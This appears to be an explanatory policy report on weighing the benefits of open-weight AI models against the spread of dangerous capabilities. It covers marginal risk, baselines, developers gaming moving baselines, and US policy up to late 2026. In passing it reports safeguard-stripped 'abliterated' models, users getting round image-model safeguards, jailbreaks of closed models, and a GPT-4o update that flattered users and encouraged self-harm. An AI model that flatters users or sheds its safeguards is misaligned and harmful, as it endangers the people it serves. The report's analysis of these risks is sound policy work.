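# Weighing open AI models against the spread of dangerous capabilities: why there is no agreed measure

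## What open release means and what a common measure would need

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output. This is the main expense in making a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run and change the model without paying to train it again.

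Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of major models. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but not others. Publication lets researchers, hospitals and small firms use a model in ways its maker never planned for, and it lets criminals do the same. Companies, governments and researchers have argued for years about which effect is larger, and nobody has yet produced an estimate that both sides accept.

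### Levels of access

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, if at all. "Open source" is a stricter term, which in software implies that the code is public and free to reuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many AI models that companies call open are released without the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

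Openness also comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues now use seven. Their scheme refers to APIs, which are connections through which one program sends requests to another, and to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Usual label |
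|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot | Closed |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from other software | Closed |
| API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tune it through the developer's service | Closed |
| Weights available for download | Run and modify it on any suitable computer | Open-weight |
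| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Study and rerun the training as well, within the licence | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | Open-weight and fully open |

Bengio and colleagues cite the image generator Midjourney v7 as one example of hosted access, Claude 4 as an example of API access, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of models with downloadable weights.

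The main step in this table is from fine-tuning through an API to downloading the weights. Before that step, the model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can log or block requests, ban users, repair faults or withdraw the model. Once users download the weights, the developer can do none of this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the dividing line in the same place.

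A model can move down the table over time, but not back up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of the problem. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

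### Five properties and their double effect

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Each property brings both benefits and risks, usually through the same mechanism.

With *broader access*, people can obtain a model without an account or anyone's approval. This gives small laboratories a model they could never have trained, but it also gives the model to people whom a company would have turned away. Restricting who may download it helps little. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights leaked. Hardware is a more serious barrier. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but according to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues therefore expect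 misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost of the hardware also keeps out legitimate users such as small hospitals.

*Easier modification* lets a university fine-tune a model for a minority language or a law firm adapt it to drafting. It also lets people remove safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Removing them is common. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a search for "abliterated", slang for a model that no longer refuses requests, returned more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

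*Local use* keeps data on the user's own machines, which matters in medicine and finance. It can also matter in a security emergency. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the company used an open model on its own systems. Attackers can also use open models without being bound by a provider's rules.

*Weak monitoring* follows from local use. The developer of an open model normally can't see what people do with it. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found and banned accounts using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, which it could detect because Claude runs on systems it oversees. The lack of monitoring appeals to well-intentioned users with confidential work. But Kapoor and colleagues note that when people rent an open model from a specialised hosting company, the host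 knows which model is running and could help to police its use.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates *irreversibility* by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not anyone who already has the file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), sees a benefit in this permanence, because no provider can change or retire a model that others have built on. Scientists who want to repeat an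 experiment need the same model to remain available and unchanged.

Some benefits depend on several of these properties at once. Research into a model's internal workings often requires its weights, and tracing the source of a bias may require the training data too. Competition increases when a new firm can build on a free model, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this does much to reduce concentration among chip makers. Open release also disperses power by letting users, rather than a single company, decide what a model may do.

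Tse and colleagues divide the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse includes fraud, disinformation with no marker that an AI wrote it, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Much of the concern is about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people who did not have it before. Accidents include a flaw in one popular model spreading to every product built on it, with no way to force a repair on all of them. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control over AI systems because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

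### The quantity a measure would estimate

Neither list, however long, reveals whether a particular release is a good idea. For that somebody would have to estimate its net effect:

net effect = (benefit if open − benefit if closed) − (risk if open − risk if closed)

*Benefit if open* is the total value people gain from the model when its weights are public, including from research, private use, adapted versions, lower prices and better defences. *Benefit if closed* is what they would gain if the developer offered the same model only as a service, plus what they would gain from any substitutes they used instead. *Risk if open* is the expected loss after publication, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. *Risk if closed* is the same sum for the closed alternative. Some risk remains in that case because people trick closed models into misbehaving, thieves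 may steal the weights, and a rival may publish an equivalent model.

The two "closed" terms describe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release. In an invented example, a model yields a benefit of 100 if open and 90 if closed, and a harm of 12 if open and 5 if closed. The net effect of openness is 10 − 7 = 3. If the harm from opening the model were 16 instead of 12, the net effect would be −1 and the model should stay closed, even though its total benefit would still exceed its total harm by 84. Totals alone therefore can't show whether a model should be released. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used the same logic in 2024 when it considered only "marginal" benefits and risks, those that open weights add.

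Commey has written the comparison out as a formal model, which makes time explicit. The welfare that results from a release policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b(t) is the flow of benefits at time t, H(t) the expected flow of harm, ρ the rate at which the future counts for less than the present, and I a one-time expected loss, which for open release reflects the fact that nobody can recall the weights. Subtract W for controlled access from W for open release and the result is the net effect.

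With Commey's baseline inputs, open release with default safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and open release with minimal restrictions −1.955. Relative to controlled access, the net effect of openness is therefore about +0.35 with default safeguards and −0.50 with minimal restrictions. Skilled users can remove the default safeguards, but in the model they still help by deterring casual misusers. Commey chose these inputs for illustration, and the ranking changes with them. When he tried 2,048 combinations, controlled access scored best in 18.3%; this fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. The mathematics is sound enough, but he lists six quantities the model needs that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers would take to find a substitute and how many attackers only an easy public release would bring in.

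### Six conditions for an agreed measure

People who disagree about open release would have reason to accept the same estimate of the net effect only if it met six conditions.

1. *Same counterfactual.* The benefit side and the risk side must compare the release with the same alternative. If one study compares an open model with having no AI at all, and another compares its dangers with those of a closed chatbot, subtracting the second result from the first will flatter openness. The choice of baseline can mislead even when both sides share it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a warning against judging each open release only by the risk of the previous one. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, which may look tolerable every time, the total rises by 63%.

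2. *Openness isolated from AI in general.* A clinic that drafts its notes with an open model benefits mostly from AI. Only what a closed model could not have given it, such as keeping patient records in the building, belongs to openness. Likewise, a fraudulent email that the sender could have written with a closed chatbot is not a cost of open weights. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from open science and open-source software, which is at best indirect evidence about this difference.

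3. *One unit.* Savings come in dollars and epidemics in deaths, while dispersed power has no accepted unit at all. Commey's scores are in "normalized" welfare units, so the model assumes a rate of exchange between these things and does not supply one.

4. *One period.* An estimate cannot set one year of savings against several decades in which the weights remain in circulation. Even over a shared period, the discount rate can decide the result. At Commey's illustrative 0.35 a year, a loss ten years away keeps about 3% of its weight; at 0.03 a year it keeps about 74%.

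5. *Rare, very large losses, and who bears them.* A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that ten million people die has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 1,000. Many people would nevertheless pay more to prevent the catastrophe. How much more depends on risk tolerance, which is a value judgement, and Commey's model accordingly takes the social cost of catastrophe as an input. Distribution raises a similar difficulty. A developer may gain customers from a release while the costs of misuse fall on strangers whom it does not compensate, and a single total hides this.

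6. *Checkable against outcomes.* An estimate should imply something that observers can later find to be true or false, for example that a release will lead to a certain number of additional network break-ins within a year. At present it would be hard to check. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers struggle to track where open models spread and what people do with them, and NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might appear only after its release. Testing before release is thin as well. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

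## The marginal risk framework of 2024

The paper that listed the five properties of open models also proposed a procedure for analysing their dangers, and much of the later work on open release starts from it. Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed so sharply about the risks partly because each group had analysed a different piece of the problem under different assumptions. They suggested asking, for every alleged danger, how much an open model adds to what people could already do, and they called this addition marginal risk.

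Kapoor and colleagues presented the paper in July 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It is a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report a large experiment. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and nonprofits, though some worked for organisations that build or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The idea is a few months older than the paper. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, an earlier policy brief had urged people to judge open models against closed ones or pre-existing technologies.

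### Calculating marginal risk

The calculation is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected loss with the release − expected loss at the baseline

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allowed several baselines, including the present state of the world, older technology such as web search, and a closed release of the same model. In an invented example, a type of fraud would cost victims $100 million a year without AI. Closed chatbots raise the loss to $130 million, and the open models already in circulation raise it to $138 million. A new model would raise it to $139 million as a closed service, or $140 million with open weights.

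| Baseline | Loss at the baseline | Marginal risk of the open release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100m | $40m |
| Closed models only | $130m | $10m |
| Everything already available | $138m | $2m |
| Everything already available, plus the new model as a closed service | $139m | $1m |

All four answers are correct. A net-effect calculation requires the $1 million figure, because it measures only the effect of opening this particular model. The $40 million figure includes damage that earlier models already do. If a report gives a marginal risk without naming the baseline, the figure could be any of the four.

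*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Subtracting a baseline also works better for harms that existed before AI, such as fraud and hacking, than for an AI system escaping human control, which has no pre-AI equivalent.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), gives a practical reason not to estimate total risk directly: catastrophes are so rare and depend so much on context that nobody can put a reliable number on it. Comparing the risk in two situations can be easier than measuring it in either one.

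### Six steps and a worked case

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their procedure from threat modelling in computer security, where an analyst works out who might attack a system and how before deciding what to protect. They applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse, one of which was the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent.

The analyst begins with *threat identification*, which means describing the misuse, how people carry it out, and what resources they have. In this case, individuals or online groups use software to make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.

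The next step is to assess the *existing risk*, the harm that would occur without open models. People had used Photoshop to make fake sexualised images for years, and face-swapping programs later made this easier. One Telegram bot using these older techniques produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Some offenders used fake images for extortion.

*Existing defences* did little to stop people making the images, since the software ran on ordinary computers and was already widespread. They worked better against distribution. For example, the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

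The analyst looks for *evidence of marginal risk* only at the fourth step, and in this case there was plenty. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shared the tuned version, people with no technical skill could use it. Companies with closed image models can block such requests, but users of open models easily got round the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents with identifiable victims.

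The fifth step is to assess the *ease of defending* against the new risk. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is no longer realistic. Hosting sites can still remove models tuned to make these images, and legislators can penalise people who make or share them, although anonymous and encrypted channels make such laws harder to enforce.

Finally, the analyst records *uncertainty and assumptions*. Better safeguards in future models would not affect models already in circulation, and abuse could move to small platforms that don't moderate. The paper concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk here and that good defences would be hard to find.

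By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in their other case, automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. They gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both identified the problem. The provider of a closed model would also struggle to block such requests, because defenders make them too.

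One piece of code is weak evidence for that, and the judgement also relied on assumptions they had recorded at step six. These were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the offence–defence balance. By 2026 this was in doubt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. The framework handles this well enough, because readers can see which assumption to revisit. But the verdict of "low" applied to the models of early 2024 and shouldn't be quoted as a standing result.

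### Scoring seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess earlier studies. For each of seven types of misuse, they picked one study that discussed openness and recorded whether it had covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies identified the threat clearly, but far fewer showed that open models had made it worse.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What Kapoor and colleagues found missing on this step |
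|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | Whether AI-written messages get past the filters in email services and operating systems |
| Cyberattacks using malware | None | Any incident involving an open model, or a comparison with web search and closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper content changes minds, and what it costs to distribute |
| Biological weapons | None | A comparison with information already on the internet |
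| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | A thorough comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Sexual images of real people | Partial | A comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Nothing |

In their study of biological weapons, Gopal and colleagues (2023) argued that people without training could use models with public weights to obtain a pandemic virus. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study did not examine how such a person would proceed without a model, or test whether the safeguards on closed models would withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet for finding the relevant information. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also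 needs materials, which suppliers can control. The objections to the method still stand, but the two studies tested the models available at the time and do not show what the models of 2026 add.

On cybersecurity, Seger and colleagues (2023) described the creation of malware too vaguely, without saying who would create it or how common malware attacks already were.

The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), shows what sufficient evidence looks like. They established a baseline by finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and documented that users had disabled its watermarking. Later evidence supports the concern, with Casper and colleagues reporting that modified open image models have since become the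 most common tools for producing synthetic abuse material.

One study per misuse type is a small sample, and some of these studies were not designed to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete score does not make a study wrong. A blank at step four means that nobody has shown an added risk, not that somebody has looked and found the risk to be small. How a decision-maker should treat a blank depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the six steps leave open. Someone who wants safety demonstrated first will withhold a model that others would release because nobody has demonstrated harm.

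Evidence about rare catastrophes could take a very long time to arrive, because the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Testing does not remove this difficulty. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

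### How small increases accumulate

If a government accepts any release that raises a risk by no more than 10% above its level just before that release, ten releases can raise the risk to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer truthfully reported a 10% increase. Even without compounding, ten increases of 10% of the original risk would double it. Ten is not a large number compared with the 37 recent model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed, although few of those can have added close to 10% to any serious risk.

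*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, raises a form of this objection. It calls judging each open release by the previous one "bad risk management policy", because an open model stays in the baseline permanently. The researchers still consider marginal risk useful for comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search.

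A 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, names two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves with every release. Chen and Alaga found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which one they used. They warn that with a moving baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

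Developers can also game a moving baseline. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each model by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Under a 5% limit, for example, a model that adds 10% would fail, but two successive models that add 4.9% each would pass. Risk also grows with the number of developers. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1% a month, or roughly 10% between them. Compounded over a year, that would more than triple the risk.

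No reply in this literature disputes the arithmetic. Defenders of a moving baseline argue that a fixed one can be unfair or pointless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It concedes that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep" and calls the choice an open question. Williams and colleagues report similar reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's strict safeguards may not make the world much safer if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. If either company relaxed its safeguards for this reason, its policy would require it to acknowledge the risk or the change openly, and OpenAI's would also require it to remain more protective than the competitor.

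The framework's fifth step suggests another answer, though Kapoor and colleagues do not make this inference in reply to the objection. Society's defences change between releases, and if they reduced the risk by about 9% each time, they would cancel out a series of 10% increases. That is conceivable for software, where a patch can reach millions of machines quickly. It is less plausible for biological weapons because, according to the Berkeley paper, physical defences usually take longer and cost more.

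The objection therefore shows that a moving baseline is inadequate as the only test, but it doesn't invalidate subtracting the baseline risk. A fixed baseline attributes to a new model risks that would remain if the developer withheld it. It is sensible to report both figures, using the marginal one to judge the individual release and the cumulative one to decide whether the total risk is too high. Chen and Alaga similarly recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable.

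### Two developers with equal models

The order of releases matters in the accumulation problem. A different problem arises when two developers plan to release equivalent models at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a criminal needs only one of the models, so the harm is 10 if either or both are released and 0 if neither is.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0 | 10 |
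| **A releases** | 10 | 10 |

If A expects B to release, the marginal risk of A's model is 10 − 10 = 0. B makes the same calculation about A and also gets 0. Both release, causing a harm of 10, even though each calculated that its own release would add none.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already warned in 2024 that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Meta's 2025 safety framework contains a rule with the same weakness. Williams and colleagues report that a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this rule would prevent either of two equivalent models from ever reaching the threshold.

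Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Any of the three companies could have cited the others' models to argue that its own release changed little.

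A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* worked through a more extreme version, about building superintelligent AI rather than publishing weights. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to succeed determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two. Each of the three could therefore claim to add only 2.88 percentage points, and together these claims would account for less than 9 of the 89 points.

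Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even without their mine. Some courts still hold all the owners liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

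In practice, the second model usually adds some risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it to add none: criminals know about the other model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents are different because a second model that gives bad medical advice will reach more people. These points narrow the gap between the individual and the combined effect but don't close it.

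The example shows that marginal risk is measured for a particular decision, so it depends on who is deciding. This conclusion, like the numbers in the table, is this report's own reasoning. If B's release is certain, A cannot prevent the harm alone, and zero is the right figure for A's decision. A government that can set rules for both developers is choosing between 10 and 0, and should use 10. Timing also changes the figure. If B will follow only after six months, A's release is responsible for the harm done in those six months, so the estimate depends on how quickly competitors catch up.

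### Marginal benefit

The same subtraction applies to benefits. A hospital that could already run a suitable open model gains only the improvement in quality when a new one is released. In the example of the two developers, suppose the public gains 30 in total whether one or both models are available. If B releases its model, the marginal benefit of A's model is also zero.

Mixing full and marginal figures gives wrong totals. An analyst who counts the full benefit of 30 and a marginal harm of 0 for each release will score each at +30, or +60 for the pair, when the two together are worth 30 − 10 = 20. Counting full harm and marginal benefit instead would score each at −10 and make a worthwhile pair look like a net harm. This arithmetic is again the report author's own, and it assumes perfect substitutes. Real models differ, so a second one may lower prices or suit other users, and it may also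 offer criminals something extra.

Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They acknowledge that their framework has no way to trade marginal benefits against marginal risks and leaves out what is lost when a model is not released. They also describe the economic benefits as largely undocumented, and note that these might not appear if people choose models for quality rather than openness. But they apply the six steps only to the risks, and list the benefits with caveats. They do not ask what alternatives already existed for a claimed benefit, or grade earlier studies on whether they had shown an added gain.

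The imbalance can favour openness, because the dangers are judged more sceptically than the advantages. It also affects rules that relax as a model falls further behind the best closed ones. The marginal risk of another open model is likely to be smaller when its capabilities are older, but the marginal benefit shrinks too.

### Later use and remaining gaps

A US government inquiry and the international expert reports took up marginal risk, and some companies have since written it into their policies. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six of which referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. This use is narrower and more permissive than the one Kapoor and colleagues proposed, because it can justify weakening safeguards.

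Tse and colleagues use the idea to decide how much scrutiny an open release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, standard evaluations for models at the same level, and lighter measures for models well below it. They also concede that small increases can compound, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. One weakness of their scale is that it compares open models with closed ones that have safeguards and monitoring. For a criminal whom a provider would block, the relevant comparison is with the best model available without those protections. An open model could lag well behind the best closed models and still greatly increase what that person can do.

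Two later papers try to quantify steps two and four. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small firms, comparing a world without significant AI use with one in which all the attackers use AI fully. This comparison is more exact than anything in the 2024 paper, but because its baseline is a world without significant AI use, it measures the effect of AI in general. Isolating the effect of openness would require running the same scenarios again with attackers limited to closed models.

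Step one is less settled than the 2024 scores suggested. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. It proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would set these before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Otherwise, two teams can report different marginal risks for the same model because one assumed a lone amateur and the other a funded group.

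The choice of baseline is still unresolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines and warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in absolute risk. More than two years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for models to be compared systematically with existing tools and closed models, Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not do this. Casper and colleagues, who include four of the 2024 authors, add that open models are hard to track, which hampers any comparison of their benefits and drawbacks.

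## The US inquiry of 2024 and the lag between closed and open models

In 2024 the US government tried to weigh the benefits and risks of open release for a whole class of models. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend a policy on powerful models with public weights. The department gave the task to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and sent its report to the president in July.

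NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against these uses.

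NTIA acknowledged that its size condition excluded many capable open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that new small models kept matching older large ones. A developer could therefore leave the regulated class by making its model more efficient.

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, accepting or promoting openness, and continuing to evaluate the models while building the capacity to respond. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chose the third, advising the government not to restrict weights "at this time" but to keep the option of doing so for certain classes of model.

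NTIA concluded that the evidence could not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. Models were changing too fast for existing ones to reveal much about their successors. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* adds that even if analysts could predict performance perfectly, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". A test score measures what a model can do, but not how many people will use it for harm or good, or what they would have done without it.

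The finding was neutral about the evidence, but it favored openness in practice, because weights stay public when nobody can prove either case. NTIA was open about this and placed its advice within a long US tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology, which in effect puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

### The monitoring NTIA proposed

NTIA's plan had three stages. The government would first collect evidence by encouraging standards, compelling audits and disclosures where appropriate, supporting research on current and future models, and maintaining risk indicators and thresholds. It would then evaluate that evidence by developing benchmarks, keeping enough experts on staff, and measuring capability lag, the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed model's level of ability. Finally, it could act by restricting access to models or by other means.

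The lag between closed and open models belongs in this plan because it lets the government use tests of closed models as early warnings. If open models usually catch up after eight months, the government has about eight months to prepare once a closed model can do something dangerous. NTIA expected open models to follow within "months or years", which is too vague to plan around.

Commenters disagreed about the length of the lag. The Center for AI Policy put it at about 18 months, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about 28 months between GPT-2 and an open equivalent, but only eight to ten between GPT-3.5 and the open models that rivalled it. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, and EleutherAI said the answer depended mostly on funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology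 suggested asking the developers, but acknowledged that they might not want to answer.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, does much of the collecting and evaluating that NTIA proposed. It tests open models and estimates when closed models reached similar abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards.

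CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face after its release on 16 June and dated its report 8 July, so the findings came about three weeks too late to influence the decision to publish. CAISI also attached no consequence to any score, although NTIA had wanted thresholds that would prompt officials to consider acting.

### US policy in late 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI, and in August the White House showed companies a framework for vetting advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the voluntary review would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes the exemption as one for American open-weight models and says officials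 might review such models later if their abilities increase sharply. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check which description is right.

The exemption makes some sense if open models are well behind. Dahlkamp and colleagues observed that open models did not yet match the most advanced US models. Nine days after that report, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a release that no American vetting scheme would have covered even without the exemption. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

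Export policy has a similar gap. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled exports of some closed weights but excluded published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises this arrangement. A commentary in Just Security defends the exclusion, arguing that controls on public information would be easy to evade and could damage American influence.

The government has since shown that it can cut off access to a closed model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A similar order could not have the same effect on weights that people have already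 downloaded.

By November the administration supported open-weight models but was worried about Chinese ones. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, a Reuters story, quotes a White House official describing "strong support for" open-weight models as long-standing policy, and the Energy Department runs an initiative to promote them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were also considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, though they had not restricted the models or punished their makers.

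Critics disagree about what should come next. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish their weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to pay American developers tens of billions of dollars for safer open models. He believes a US ban would leave the world using Chinese models with weaker protections. His case would be stronger with an estimate of how many users would switch and how much safer the American models would be.

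### How a lag is calculated

Most of the recent estimates of the general lag come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 39 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A simple average of the scores would not work because developers and evaluators test different models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are harder than others.

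The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form it assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

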